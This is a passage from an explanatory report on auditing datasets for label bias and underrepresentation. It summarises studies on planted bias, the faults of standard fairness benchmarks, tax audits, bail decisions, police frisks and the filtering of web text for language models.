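Suppose prejudiced supervisors record some successful women as failures. Those women resemble the other successful employees in every column except the label, so a model separates women who have the favourable label from women who lack it less well. The separation difference should then rise. When Ceccon and colleagues added label bias to datasets, the difference rose in nearly all of them, and it stayed roughly flat when they added other kinds of bias. The main exception was the COMPAS data, where the difference hardly moved, so an investigator relying on it would have missed even severe label bias.

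It can also give a false alarm. Suppose 50 of 100 men have an 80% chance of success and the other 50 have a 20% chance, while among 100 women the numbers are 20 and 80. The model's scores equal these chances exactly, the outcomes match them, and every label is correct. Counting ties as half, the model ranks 80% of pairs of men correctly and 72% of pairs of women. A successful man outranks an unsuccessful woman 87% of the time, while a successful woman outranks an unsuccessful man only 65% of the time. The separation difference is

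[(0.80 − 0.72) + (0.87 − 0.65)] / 2 = 0.15

even though there is no label bias at all. It is positive because more of the men have high scores. Ceccon and colleagues give no threshold above which a value should cause concern. They also accept that it may be impossible to tell biased data from accurate data about groups that differ.

They combine the representation difference, the separation difference and the AUC for proxies into a Data Bias Profile, a short summary that could accompany a dataset. To demonstrate it, they compared Adult, with marital status as the protected attribute, and Folktables, a newer collection of US census data. Adult had strong proxies and a high separation difference, while Folktables had weak proxies and a low separation difference. As they expected, deleting the column most closely related to the protected attribute reduced unfairness in Adult but made little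 difference in Folktables. Two datasets are a weak test, but the profile seems more useful for choosing a remedy than for proving prejudice.

### Planting bias on purpose

Nobody knows how much bias a real dataset already contains, so Ceccon and colleagues added known amounts and measured the effect. They used five tables and two collections of medical images, which gave eight settings because they studied one table, Adult, by sex and again by marital status. In some experiments they removed 20%, 80% or all of the disadvantaged group from the training data, and in others they changed the same proportions of that group's favourable labels to unfavourable ones. They left the test data unchanged and repeated each experiment ten times.

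Their main outcome was the equal opportunity gap:

gap = TPR(advantaged group) − TPR(disadvantaged group)

The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of people with the favourable label whom the model correctly identifies. A simple model trained on Adult without planted bias correctly identified 61% of high-earning men and 53% of high-earning women, a gap of 0.08. The table shows the average gaps for simple models on the tables of records and neural networks on the images.

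| Data and protected attribute | AUC for guessing the attribute | No planted bias | Whole group removed | 20% of labels flipped | All labels flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, sex | 0.93 | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.55 |
| Adult, marital status | 0.99 | 0.36 | 0.29 | 0.43 | 0.63 |
| COMPAS, race | 0.69 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| Crime in US communities, race | 0.98 | 0.33 | 0.28 | 0.39 | 0.67 |
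| Folktables employment, race | 0.68 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| German credit, age | 0.79 | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| Chest X-rays, sex | 1.00 | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.48 |
| Skin images, skin type | 0.89 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.28 |

Flipping a fifth of women's favourable labels in the Adult dataset had as harmful an effect as removing every woman from the training data. Removing 80% of the women had little effect, with a gap of 0.09. Because Adult is large, more than 2,000 women remained, which was evidently enough for a simple model. A group's share of the data therefore may not show whether a model has enough examples of that group.

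The damage from flipped labels follows from simple arithmetic. If someone flips a share f of women's favourable labels at random, then for a woman with features x

P(recorded as high income | x) = (1 − f) × P(high income | x)

If a model predicts high income when the estimated probability exceeds 50%, and its inputs distinguish women from men, it will predict high income only for women whose true probability is at least 0.5/(1 − f). With f = 20%, the threshold for women rises from 50% to 62.5%. Once f exceeds 50%, no woman can meet it. The results were close to this. The share of high-earning women whom the model classified correctly fell from 53% to 40% with a fifth of the labels flipped, and to 7% with four-fifths flipped. For men, the share stayed at about 60% throughout.

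The researchers had kept the protected attribute out of the models' inputs, so the model that learned to reject nearly all high-earning women must have relied on proxies for sex. As the researchers deleted those proxies one by one, flipped labels had less and less effect on the gap.

The gap barely changed in COMPAS, where the proxies for race are weak, but the flipped labels still damaged the models. When all of Black defendants' favourable labels ("did not reoffend") were flipped, the share of White defendants without a new offence whom the model correctly identified fell from 85% to 22%, and for Black defendants it fell from 68% to 7%. The model could not easily separate the people whose labels were wrong from everyone else, so it predicted reoffending much more often for both groups, and the gap stayed about the same because both rates fell so far. Another type of model correctly identified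 no one without a new offence in either group, so its gap was exactly zero, which counts as perfect equal opportunity.

### How far to trust these results

Ceccon and colleagues conclude that people worry too much about underrepresentation in training data and that label bias matters more. Their results on the Adult dataset clearly support this for moderate amounts of bias. Removing 20% of the women left the gap at 0.09, while flipping 20% of the women's favourable labels raised it to 0.21. Several features of the experiments make the wider conclusion less certain.

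The paper describes its test data as unbiased, but according to a footnote this means only that the data are a random sample of the original dataset. If the original labels are biased, as they could be in COMPAS, where they record arrests, the test labels share that bias. The experiments therefore show the effect of adding label bias to data that may already contain an unknown amount of it. The gaps in the "no planted bias" column do not necessarily show that people who truly merited a favourable decision were treated differently.

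Some of the tests are also very small. The German credit data has 1,000 records, and each test used a tenth of them. On average, a test set would contain about 11 borrowers aged 25 or under with good credit, so one person could change the group's true positive rate by nine percentage points. The large variation between runs is therefore not surprising. The tests on skin images would include roughly 65 images of very dark skin with the condition the model was supposed to find.

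Real prejudice probably doesn't work like a random flip, either. A supervisor might underrate mothers more than other women, or give women low ratings only when their work is hard to judge. The model could then learn a bias against only some women, and an average for all women might hide much of it.

Their most surprising claim is that when labels are even slightly biased, it may be better to leave the disadvantaged group out of the training data. With 20% of labels flipped, leaving the group out narrowed the average gap in six of the eight settings, but most of the differences were smaller than one standard deviation, a measure of how much the results varied between runs. For sex in Adult, the gap narrowed by 0.01, with a standard deviation of 0.08. The change was clearly larger than the standard deviation only for marital status (0.13 against 0.06), and that gap narrowed even without planted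 label bias. These results are averages over ten runs, so a developer who builds one model can't count on getting them.

This is weak support for excluding anyone. Ceccon and colleagues warn against using their results to justify neglecting inclusion. They suggest that when good records of a disadvantaged group are scarce, developers should save them for testing. That advice seems sound however it affects training, because nobody can measure a model's errors on a group that is missing from the test data.

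Underrepresentation also appears to matter more for images than for tables. Besides the equal opportunity gap, Ceccon and colleagues measured the gap in balanced accuracy, which averages a model's success on people with and without the favourable label. On chest X-rays, removing all women moved this gap from 0.01 in women's favour to 0.02 against them. On skin images, removing only a fifth of the images of very dark skin moved it from 0.01 in that group's favour to 0.03 against it. These changes are small but statistically significant. Among the tables, only Adult showed a significant change.

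*Retiring Adult* (Ding, Hardt and colleagues, 2021) reports a similar contrast. More data did not reliably reduce the gaps between groups in its tests on census tables, whereas more representative data can reduce them in tasks such as image and speech recognition. A likely reason is that what a model learns about men's education and income often applies to women too, while a model trained without images of dark skin has no examples of how a disease looks on it. The earlier smile detector fits this explanation, since it improved when the engineer added photographs of women. The medical evidence is thin, though, because it comes from two image collections, and the software that extracted the X-ray labels from radiologists' reports may have introduced errors.

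### Searching without naming a group

All the measures described so far require an investigator to know which groups to compare and who belongs to them. Many organizations don't have this information, and in Europe data protection law restricts collecting some of it, such as ethnicity and religion.

Dai, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Risk of Discriminatory Bias in Classification Datasets*, tried to predict the risk of bias from general properties of a dataset. They generated artificial tables of 2,000 to 20,000 rows and planted bias in regions of the data that stood for unnamed groups. For each table they calculated about fifty properties, such as how balanced the labels are and how much the people with different labels overlap. They then trained models to predict several measures of bias from these properties. They conclude that the properties give an early warning with little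 effort and that using them requires no expert knowledge of vulnerable groups.

It is less clear what triggers the warning. According to the supplement by Dai and colleagues, the prediction for one of their three bias scores relied heavily on a property that probably stands in for the number of possible labels, which has nothing to do with prejudice. When they removed that property, the error rose by only 1.2%, but the model then relied on a closely related one. A method that learns from planted bias may also do worse on real records, where nobody designed the bias.

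Suárez Ferreira, Slavkovik and Casillas (2025) explored a related idea that does require knowing the groups. They used artificial data with several kinds of planted bias to study whether a difference in how hard two groups are to classify is an early sign of unfairness.

Clustering takes a different approach and looks for the groups themselves. Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm*, improved a method called hierarchical bias-aware clustering, which works as follows:

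1. Choose a measure of bias that has a value for each person, such as whether the system flagged that person as high risk.
2. Put everyone in a single cluster.
3. Find the cluster in which the measure varies most, and split it into two clusters of people with similar features.
4. Repeat until further splits would make the clusters too small.
5. Test whether the measure differs between each cluster and everyone else.

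The last step needs care, because a search for the worst-treated cluster will always find one that looks worse than the rest, even in random data. Holstege and colleagues therefore build the clusters on 80% of the records and run the tests on the other 20%. They also require stronger evidence when they test more clusters.

One test of the method used data on 214,599 Dutch students whom a government agency had scored for the risk of misusing college grants. The method produced three clusters, in which the agency's system had flagged 3%, 19% and 50% of the students. Students in the third cluster were more often in vocational education and tended to live close to their parents. National statistics suggested that about 41% of them had a non-European migration background, compared with 10% and 17% in the other two clusters. Without using any data on ethnicity, the method had found a group that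 overlapped with a protected one.

But this was an easy test. The agency's rule used only three characteristics, and the method sorted students by the same three, so one cluster was likely to have a high rate of flags. The link to migration background came from the national statistics. Without them, an auditor would have known that the system often flagged vocational students who lived near their parents, but not that it flagged members of an ethnic minority more often. Holstege and colleagues also had to measure flags instead of mistakes, because the agency had checked only 3,179 students and didn't know the true outcome for the rest. They say that the tool can't establish illegal discrimination and should be a starting point for human experts.

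### The faults of the standard datasets

Adult, COMPAS and German credit are the three most used datasets in research on algorithmic fairness, according to *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets*. Many claims about which methods reduce bias depend on them, and all three have serious faults.

Ding and colleagues counted more than 300 fairness papers that used the Adult dataset. Its main problem is the $50,000 income cutoff. In 1994 the median US income was $26,000, and $50,000 was at the 76th percentile of all incomes, the 88th percentile for Black people and the 89th for women. A model could predict that every woman earns less than $50,000 and be right about 89% of the time. A standard model is therefore more accurate for women (92.7%) and Black people (91.4%) than for the whole population (85%), whereas the usual worry is that models are less accurate for disadvantaged groups.

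Ding and colleagues rebuilt the dataset from the original survey with each person's actual income, then moved the cutoff between $6,000 and $70,000. The gaps in demographic parity and equal opportunity changed a great deal, as did the accuracy lost in removing them. Achieving demographic parity reduced accuracy much more at a cutoff near $25,000 than at one near $50,000. A researcher who used only the standard version, with its $50,000 cutoff, could easily conclude that fairness requires little loss of accuracy.

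Folktables, created to replace the Adult dataset, has five prediction tasks based on census surveys of millions of households. Even with this better data, results from one US state did not carry over to another. The size of the gaps between groups and the effect of methods for reducing them varied widely between states, and a model trained in one state could become more or less fair when used in another.

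The German credit data describes 1,000 loans from 1973 to 1975. The bank had approved all of them, so the table has no data on applicants the bank refused. It also has a far higher share of bad loans than the bank really had, because whoever compiled it wanted enough of them to study. The documentation reversed the codes for foreign workers, which made it look as though fewer than 5% of the borrowers were German. The UCI Machine Learning Repository's *South German Credit* (2019) is a corrected version whose description reports "severe errors" in the original's coding.

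The worst error concerns sex. According to the original documentation, each code in one column applied only to men or only to women. But one code covers both single men and women who are married, separated or divorced, so nobody can work out a borrower's sex from the table. Many studies still used this data to measure discrimination between men and women, some of them years after the correction, so the two groups they compared were partly mixed together.

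The COMPAS data uses arrests as a stand-in for offences and contains the processing mistake that inflated the reoffending rate. In *It's COMPASlicated*, Bao, Zhou and colleagues found many more errors and biases in this kind of data. In a presentation of the work, Bao and colleagues point out that someone else usually records a defendant's race by observation, so even the protected attribute may be wrong. Some of the risk factors that COMPAS uses are missing from the file, which also doesn't clearly indicate who was in jail before trial and so had less opportunity to be arrested for a new offence. Recent users of the data can also introduce errors. Ceccon and colleagues list White defendants as 60% of their COMPAS data, whereas Black defendants make up 60% in ProPublica's counts, which looks like a mix-up of the two groups.

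Bao and colleagues argue that such data is a poor fit for comparing fairness methods and that good results on it are weak evidence of what would happen in a court. Researchers have found it hard to stop using the data, and each new paper that uses it gives later researchers another reason to do the same. *Beyond Incompatibility* (2022) accepts the criticisms but still reports results on COMPAS, because the earlier method it improves on used the same data. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) includes all three standard datasets because they are the field's usual benchmark, though it acknowledges their problems and adds tests on the newer census data from Ding and colleagues.

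Better documentation would have prevented some of the mistakes researchers made with these datasets. In electronics, every component comes with a datasheet that lists its characteristics, test results and recommended uses. In *Datasheets for Datasets*, Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues proposed the same for data. Their datasheet is a set of questions for a dataset's creators, covering why they made it, what it contains, how they collected it and what others should use it for.

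For label bias, it is most important to know who assigned the labels and what information they used. No calculation on the table can recover this. An "unsuccessful" label based on sales figures is very different from one based on a manager's opinion, but both look the same in a column of zeros and ones.

Datasheets depend on people's memory and honesty, and even a dataset's creators may not be able to answer every question. Reconstructing the answers later takes a lot of work. Adult's documentation listed the source only as the "1994 Census database", which could have meant several different surveys. Ding and colleagues worked out the likely survey from the documentation of a related dataset. They then matched Adult's 15 columns against more than 400 candidate variables, and two still have no exact match.

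## Checking labels against outside evidence

An investigator can learn from good documentation who assigned the labels in a dataset, but checking whether the labels are right requires outside evidence, such as an independent estimate of how many of a company's employees actually succeeded. Researchers have found several ways to get such evidence, all of which rest on assumptions.

### A second measure of the same thing

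Many US health systems run programs that give extra care to patients with complex needs. Places are limited, so the health systems use commercial software to rank patients by risk. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines one widely used product, which its developers had trained to predict the cost of a patient's care.

The researchers also had information on how ill the patients were, so they could compare Black and White patients with the same score. The Black patients were considerably sicker, with more signs of uncontrolled illness, which showed that the score did not measure need equally well in both groups. The cause was the use of spending as the label. Because access to care is unequal, health systems spend less on Black patients than on White patients who are just as ill, so a model that predicts spending will underestimate Black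 patients' needs. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that correcting the disparity would raise the proportion of patients receiving extra help who are Black from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The cost records were accurate, but the software's developers had used them as a stand-in for something else. Testing how well the model predicted costs would not have revealed the problem.

This design assumes that the second measure doesn't share the bias of the first. That assumption is open to some doubt here, because a patient who rarely sees a doctor may have undiagnosed illnesses. But if this happens more often to Black patients, the true gap in health is larger than the measured one, so the error can't account for the finding. *The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning* notes that a second health outcome can sometimes expose label bias under mild assumptions, although investigators will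 nearly always also need experts in the field.

### Why extra features can make predictions worse

*Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) showed that giving a model every available feature can make its predictions worse when the labels are biased. Developers often do this because they expect the model to ignore useless features.

Suppose police catch one in five offences in a heavily policed neighbourhood and one in ten elsewhere. One man from each area was arrested twice last year. Suppose also that each man's number of offences next year will move halfway towards the average, which is 10 a year in both areas.

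| | Heavily policed area | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Arrests last year | 2 | 2 |
| Likely offences last year | 10 | 20 |
| Likely offences next year | 10 | 15 |
| Likely arrests next year | 2 | 1.5 |

A model that uses the neighbourhood will rate the first man as the higher risk. This correctly predicts arrests, as the model was built to do, but the court cares about offences, and for those the rating is wrong. A model that uses only the number of past arrests will give both men the same score, which is a smaller mistake.

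Zanger-Tishler and colleagues proved a general version of this for models in which the feature has a linear effect. Leaving the feature out improves predictions of the truth if, among people who are alike on all the other features, it goes up with the label but down with the truth, or the reverse. If the label differs from the truth only by random noise, the usual advice to include more information holds.

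They tested the idea on the data that Obermeyer and colleagues released, training two models to predict future costs. One used 150 features, including past medical costs and demographics, and the other used only the 128 that described current health. At every program size, the smaller model found more of the patients who went on to have at least three chronic diseases and also selected more Black patients. The public data is a synthetic imitation of the original, made to protect patients' privacy, so the size of the gain in a real hospital is uncertain.

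Arrest records can't be checked against true offences because nobody has a list of them. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues instead took 25,918 felony arrest cases from a large US county and simulated future offences under different assumptions. Including the neighbourhood made predictions worse if people arrested in heavily policed areas were less likely to reoffend than similar people arrested elsewhere, and better if they were sufficiently more likely to reoffend. A developer deciding whether to include the neighbourhood therefore has to rely on a belief about crime that the arrest records can't confirm.

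### Random checks

An agency that investigates only suspicious cases learns little about everyone else. The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) avoids this problem by also auditing a random sample of taxpayers, checking their returns almost line by line. *Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity* (2022) used these audits to show that the share of people who understate their tax rises steadily with income. Yet in the most recent years the paper covered, the IRS audited the lowest earners as often as the highest.

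In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2024) used nearly 72,000 random audits to study whether, and why, ordinary audits fall more heavily on Black taxpayers. They had data on 148 million tax returns for 2014 and about 780,000 ordinary audits, but no record of anyone's race, because the IRS doesn't collect it.

#### Guessing race from names and addresses

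They estimated each taxpayer's probability of being Black from first name, surname and neighbourhood. The method starts from the odds for the whole population and multiplies them by a ratio for each clue:

odds of being Black = population odds × first-name ratio × surname ratio × neighbourhood ratio

Each ratio is how many times as common the clue is among Black people as among everyone else. Suppose 12% of the population is Black, which gives odds of 0.12/0.88 = 0.136. If someone's first name is three times as common among Black people, the surname twice as common and the neighbourhood four times as common, the odds that the person is Black are 0.136 × 3 × 2 × 4 = 3.3, or a probability of 77%.

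Multiplying the ratios assumes that the clues are independent within each group, which is probably false. For example, people with distinctive first names may cluster in certain neighbourhoods. Elzayn and colleagues still found the estimates reasonably accurate when they checked them against the self-reported race of about 2.5 million North Carolina voters.

Even accurate probabilities of race can give a wrong estimate of the racial gap in audit rates. Suppose the IRS audits 3% of Black taxpayers and 1% of others, and a researcher has 1,000 taxpayers who each have an 80% probability of being Black and 1,000 who each have a 20% probability. The first group would have 26 audits (24 of Black taxpayers and 2 of others), and the second would have 14 (6 of Black taxpayers and 8 of others). The researcher could estimate the gap in two obvious ways.

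- **Weighting:** count each person in the first set as 80% Black and 20% non-Black, and do the reverse in the second. The audit rates come out at 2.36% and 1.64%. The gap is 0.72 points instead of 2, because each estimate mixes the two groups.
- **Drawing a line:** the audit rate rises from 1.4% to 2.6% as the probability rises from 20% to 80%. Extending that line to 0% and 100% gives a gap of 2 points, which is correct here.

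The line will also be too steep, and the estimated gap too large, if people with distinctively Black names tend to be poorer and the IRS audits poorer people more. Elzayn and colleagues proved that the true gap lies between the two estimates if Black taxpayers are audited more than others with the same estimated probability of being Black, and if audits within each race become more common as that probability rises. Both conditions held on average among the North Carolina voters.

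#### What the tax audits showed

Using the weighting method, the IRS audited an estimated 1.24% of Black taxpayers and 0.43% of others, a gap of 0.81 percentage points. Using the fitted line, the estimated gap was 1.34 points. By these estimates, Black taxpayers were 2.9 to 4.7 times as likely as others to be audited. Most of the difference arose among people who claimed the Earned Income Tax Credit, a payment to low- and middle-income workers. Software selects most of these returns for audit and has no information on race.

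Elzayn and colleagues used the random audits to test whether Black claimants were audited more because they underreported more. Suppose 2% of all Black claimants underreport by a certain amount, but 4% of the audited ones do. Then Black claimants who underreport by that amount are audited at twice the group's overall rate. Elzayn and colleagues calculated this audit rate for each race and each level of underreporting, and it was higher for Black claimants at every level.

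They then simulated what would happen if the IRS audited the same number of claimants but selected them using other targets. The table uses the weighting method.

| How the IRS chooses which claimants to audit | Black claimants audited | Other claimants audited |
|---|---|---|
| Actual audits | 3.00% | 1.04% |
| Highest predicted overclaims of credits | 2.84% | 1.09% |
| Highest true overclaims of credits | 2.31% | 1.23% |
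| Highest predicted underpayment from any source | 0.45% | 1.71% |
| Highest true underpayment from any source | 0.74% | 1.63% |

The direction of the disparity depends on what the model predicts. Black claimants more often make mistakes about which children they may claim, which leads them to overclaim credits. The largest underpayments come mostly from people hiding business income, who are disproportionately not Black. As in the hospital case, the choice of what to predict mattered a great deal, even though nobody had falsified a record.

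The IRS keeps its selection formula secret, so the conclusion that this choice caused much of the gap is inferred from public documents, which describe the program's goal as finding ineligible credit claims, and from how closely the simulation of that goal matches the actual audits. The evidence seems strong, since the first two rows of the table are nearly the same. If the IRS changed the target, it might have to do fewer audits, because auditing a claimant with substantial business income costs about $370, compared with $23 for other claimants.

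### Differences between judges

No court would release a random sample of defendants to see who commits crimes. Courts learn whether released defendants come back for trial, but never what the jailed ones would have done, which is the selective labels problem again. D'Amour (2025) explains in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* that the data for judging a new system come from the decisions of the system it is supposed to improve.

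Randomly assigning cases to judges can still help. Suppose two judges see similar defendants, and the lenient one releases 90 out of 100 while the strict one releases 80. To test a risk score, a researcher can take the 90 people the lenient judge released and use the score to pick 10 who would have been detained. The outcomes of the remaining 80 are known, so the researcher can compare them with the outcomes of the 80 people the strict judge released. This method can test detaining more people than the lenient judge did, but not releasing more, because nobody knows what the 10 people he or she jailed would have done if released.

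Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2022), in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions*, used the same kind of variation to look for discrimination by the judges themselves. They studied 595,186 New York City cases from 2008 to 2013, heard by 268 judges on a rotating schedule. Within the same court and period, judges released White defendants 6.8 percentage points more often than Black defendants. The researchers wanted to know how much of this gap would remain between defendants who would behave the same way if released, counting a missed court date or a new arrest as misconduct.

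For each race, the calculation needs only one number that is not in the court records: the share of all defendants who would commit misconduct if released. The table shows the calculation for a hypothetical judge.

| | White defendants | Black defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Defendants | 100 | 100 |
| Would commit misconduct if released (estimated) | 30 | 40 |
| Released | 80 | 70 |
| Released and committed misconduct | 20 | 22 |
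| **Release rate among those who would behave** | 60/70 = 86% | 48/60 = 80% |
| **Release rate among those who would not** | 20/30 = 67% | 22/40 = 55% |

The judge treats White defendants more leniently in the last two rows. Of all the defendants, 35% would commit misconduct, so the average gap is 0.65 × 5.7 + 0.35 × 11.7 = 7.8 points. Differences in risk explain only the other 2.2 points of the 10-point gap in release rates.

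To estimate the missing numbers, Arnold and colleagues compared judges. Strict judges tend to release only the safest defendants, so misconduct among released defendants rises with a judge's release rate. The researchers fitted a curve through the judges' results and extended it to a hypothetical judge who releases everyone. By their most cautious estimate, 34.6% of White defendants and 43.6% of Black defendants would commit misconduct if released. This difference in risk explained some of the 6.8-point gap in release rates, but 4.2 points remained between defendants with the same potential for misconduct. About 87% of the judges favoured White defendants in this sense.

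The main weakness is that the curve is extended to a hypothetical judge. However, some of the real judges released about 90% of their defendants, so the curve didn't have to be extended far. With simpler curves, the remaining gap is 5.4 points. For the gap to disappear, with White defendants' risk unchanged, 51.6% of Black defendants would have to commit misconduct, well above any of the estimates. A more serious limit for research on label bias is that misconduct includes new arrests. If police arrest released Black defendants more readily than White ones, the study's measure of misconduct doesn't correct for that.

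In *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms*, Arnold, Dobbie and Hull adapted the approach to software that recommends whom to release. The same problem arises there because the software also makes recommendations about people whom judges jailed.

### Outcome tests

In the 1950s the economist Gary Becker suggested a simpler test that uses outcomes only for the people a decision maker selected. If a bank's Black borrowers repay more often than its White borrowers, the bank has probably held Black applicants to a higher standard. *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination* (2016) notes that researchers have used the test widely, especially to study policing, and that it can give misleading results.

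A lender's standard applies to the weakest applicant it approves, but the repayment rate is an average over everyone approved. Suppose a lender approves everyone with at least a 50% chance of repaying, whatever their group.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants with a 90% chance of repaying | 60 | 20 |
| Applicants with a 60% chance | 20 | 40 |
| Applicants with a 30% chance | 20 | 40 |
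| Approved | 80 | 60 |
| Expected to repay, out of those approved | 66/80 = 82.5% | 42/60 = 70% |

Becker's test would suggest that the lender discriminates against group A, although it used one standard for everybody. Group A's borrowers repay more often because more of them are far above that standard. Researchers call this problem infra-marginality.

In *A simple, statistically robust test of discrimination*, Gaebler and Goel (2025) proposed a remedy that needs only one more number. Their test indicates discrimination against a group only if the lender approves its members less often and the approved members repay more often. In the table, the lender approves group A more often, so the test is inconclusive, as it should be. The test would also be inconclusive for this report's first table, where the lender approved fewer members of group B and fewer of them repaid.

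Assume that one group is stronger overall, meaning that its share of the applicants rises steadily as the chance of repayment rises. Under a single standard, that group would have both the higher approval rate and the higher repayment rate. A group with a lower approval rate and a higher repayment rate must therefore have faced a higher standard.

If the assumption fails, the test can be wrong. In a 2024 preprint of the paper, Gaebler and Goel describe a lender that uses the same 50% standard for two groups but can tell good borrowers from bad ones more easily in one of them. The lender approves 38% of that group, of whom 67% repay, and 50% of the other, of whom 62% repay. The test would wrongly indicate discrimination. In data on lending, law school admissions, policing and bail, the assumption held approximately, and simulated tests based on that data nearly always identified the direction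 of discrimination correctly.

Gaebler and Goel applied the test to 2.8 million police stops by 56 California agencies in 2022. Here discrimination means applying a lower standard for searching one group, and the signs are that police search that group more often but find drugs, weapons or other contraband less often. The test indicated discrimination against Black people in 33 agencies and against Hispanic people in 32, and it was inconclusive in nearly all the others. Becker's original test would have indicated discrimination against White people, compared with Black people, in about a third of the agencies.

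Gaebler and Goel acknowledge that the test assumes the outcomes are correct. That assumption is reasonable for contraband, which an officer either finds or doesn't, but much less reasonable for supervisors' ratings. If supervisors underrate women, an employer could see that the women it hired were rated no higher than the men and conclude that it had not held women to a higher standard.

### Comparing people with the same risk

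*Measuring disparate impact in human and machine decisions* (Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues, July 2026) applies a different method to a well-known set of police records, which covers 2.2 million stops of pedestrians in New York City between 2008 and 2011. Officers could frisk people they had stopped if they believed those people had a weapon. They frisked 44% of the White people they stopped, 57% of the Black people and 58% of the Hispanic people. Officers found a weapon in only 1.7% of frisks.

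Analysts usually adjust such a gap for everything in the record, including the officer's stated reasons, which reduces it to 3 or 4 points. Jung and colleagues argue that this adjustment hides part of the problem. One of the recorded reasons was "furtive movements", which officers noted at different rates for different races and which predicted weapons poorly. Adjusting for it treats a bad reason for frisking someone as a good one. Arnold and colleagues found a milder form of the same effect in New York's bail courts, where adjusting for criminal record and type of charge cut their estimate of 4.2 points by 0.7 points.

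Jung and colleagues instead used the records to estimate each person's chance of carrying a weapon, and compared people of different races with the same estimated chance. They built the model on frisks from 2008 and 2009 and applied it to stops from 2010 and 2011. Black and Hispanic people were about 15 points more likely to be frisked than White people with the same estimated risk. The gap was larger than before the adjustment because the White people officers stopped were, on average, more likely to have a weapon.

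The risk estimates come only from people officers frisked, so selective labels are a problem here as well. Officers may also have noticed things they didn't write down. To test how much this could matter, the researchers deleted 20 important items from the records, estimated everyone's risk again, and measured how far the estimates moved. Even with errors that large, the gap would be at least 7.5 points. The researchers suggest using the same method on hiring tools built on large language models, whose recommendations may not match how well applicants would do the job.

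Both police studies examine only what happened after a stop, so neither can show whether officers had good reason to make it. They also compare different people, who may differ in ways that no record captures. *Testing for racial bias using inconsistent perceptions of race* describes a way to reduce that problem by studying drivers whom police stopped more than once and recorded as Hispanic at one stop and White at another. It tests whether officers were more likely to search the same driver when they perceived the driver as Hispanic.

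## Auditing the images and text that train general models

The records in the earlier studies have one row per person and a column for the outcome. Many newer decision tools instead use general language or vision models, which learn from enormous collections of web pages or captioned images. A company that uses such a model to sort résumés may add some training data of its own, but the model has already learned associations with names, dialects and faces from material that nobody at the company has read. These collections are too large for anyone to read in full. C4, a public collection of English web text that Google researchers compiled, has 365 million documents, which would take one person almost 700 years to read at one minute per document.

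Auditors read small samples, use software to label the people in images, count which words occur near which groups, and check what the developers' filters threw away. All of this requires access to the data, but according to the survey *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026), developers usually don't publish the details. The EU's AI Act requires makers of general-purpose models to disclose a summary of their training data. But *What Carries Forward?* (2026), a study of such disclosures, distinguishes access to the source data from knowledge of how a developer selected from it. Most audits study public collections instead. For example, *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?* (2026) examines six of them, including C4 and Wikipedia, for a bias towards American English.

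### What filters remove

C4 started as an April 2019 snapshot of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Its creators removed very short documents, pages that didn't seem to be in English, and every document containing a word on a list of "bad" words. The list, originally meant to keep offensive suggestions out of a search engine's autocomplete, included ordinary words such as "sex".

In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) rebuilt the collection without the word list and found that the list had removed about 30 million documents. They sorted a random sample of 100,000 of these into 50 clusters by topic. Only 16 clusters, containing 31% of the sample, were largely sexual. Others covered science, medicine and law. They also read a small sample of removed documents that mentioned "lesbian" or "gay", and found that 22% of the first group and 36% of the second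 were neither offensive nor sexual.

"Documenting Large Webtext Corpora" examined C4, a dataset of web text from which any page containing a word on a blocklist had been removed. It used software that estimates a document's dialect from its vocabulary to find out whose writing was lost. The blocklist had removed 42% of documents in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% of those in White-aligned English. African American English made up 0.07% of the documents that remained.

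The word list doesn't explain most of that scarcity. Based on the published totals, African American English would have made up only about 0.11% of the documents even without the list. The web crawl may have contained little of it, or an earlier step, such as the test for whether a page is in English, may have removed it. The dialect software may also have missed some of it, since it was trained on tweets rather than web pages. Dodge and colleagues expect models to work less well on text from and about the groups whose documents the list removed, but they did not train models to check.

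*Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) tested four filters, including the C4 word list, on sentences from a 2024 crawl. Among sentences that at least one filter flagged, the C4 list flagged 76.8% of those that mentioned transgender people and 48.5% of those that mentioned cisgender people. The rates were 61.4% for mentions of women and 47.3% for mentions of men. A list of slurs had the opposite pattern for transgender (3.5%) and cisgender (5.7%) mentions. Because these rates exclude sentences that no filter flagged, a group's high rate may show which filter catches sentences about it, not how often filters catch them overall.

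Two linguistics students then judged 500 sentences and would have kept 88.5% of the ones that filters flagged. That figure is probably too high for filtered text in general, because the researchers chose many sentences on which the automated systems disagreed.

### Raters who find a dialect offensive

Some filters replace the word list with a classifier trained on people's ratings of what is toxic. Label bias in those ratings can affect which text later models are trained on.

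*The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) examines two widely used sets of rated tweets, one of about 25,000 and the other of about 100,000. In both, raters were more likely to call a tweet offensive or abusive if it was in African American English. Classifiers trained on the tweets learned the same pattern. Among tweets that raters had not called offensive, one classifier flagged 46% of those in African American English as offensive, compared with 9% of those in White-aligned English. The other classifier's false positive rates for "abusive" were 26% and 4.5%. *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber, 2019) also reports systematic racial bias in classifiers trained on five sets of tweets.

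These comparisons can't show that the ratings are wrong, because the tweets in the two dialects might differ in content. Sap and colleagues therefore ran an experiment in which they asked separate groups of raters about the same 1,351 tweets and gave some groups extra information. The table shows the results for tweets in African American English.

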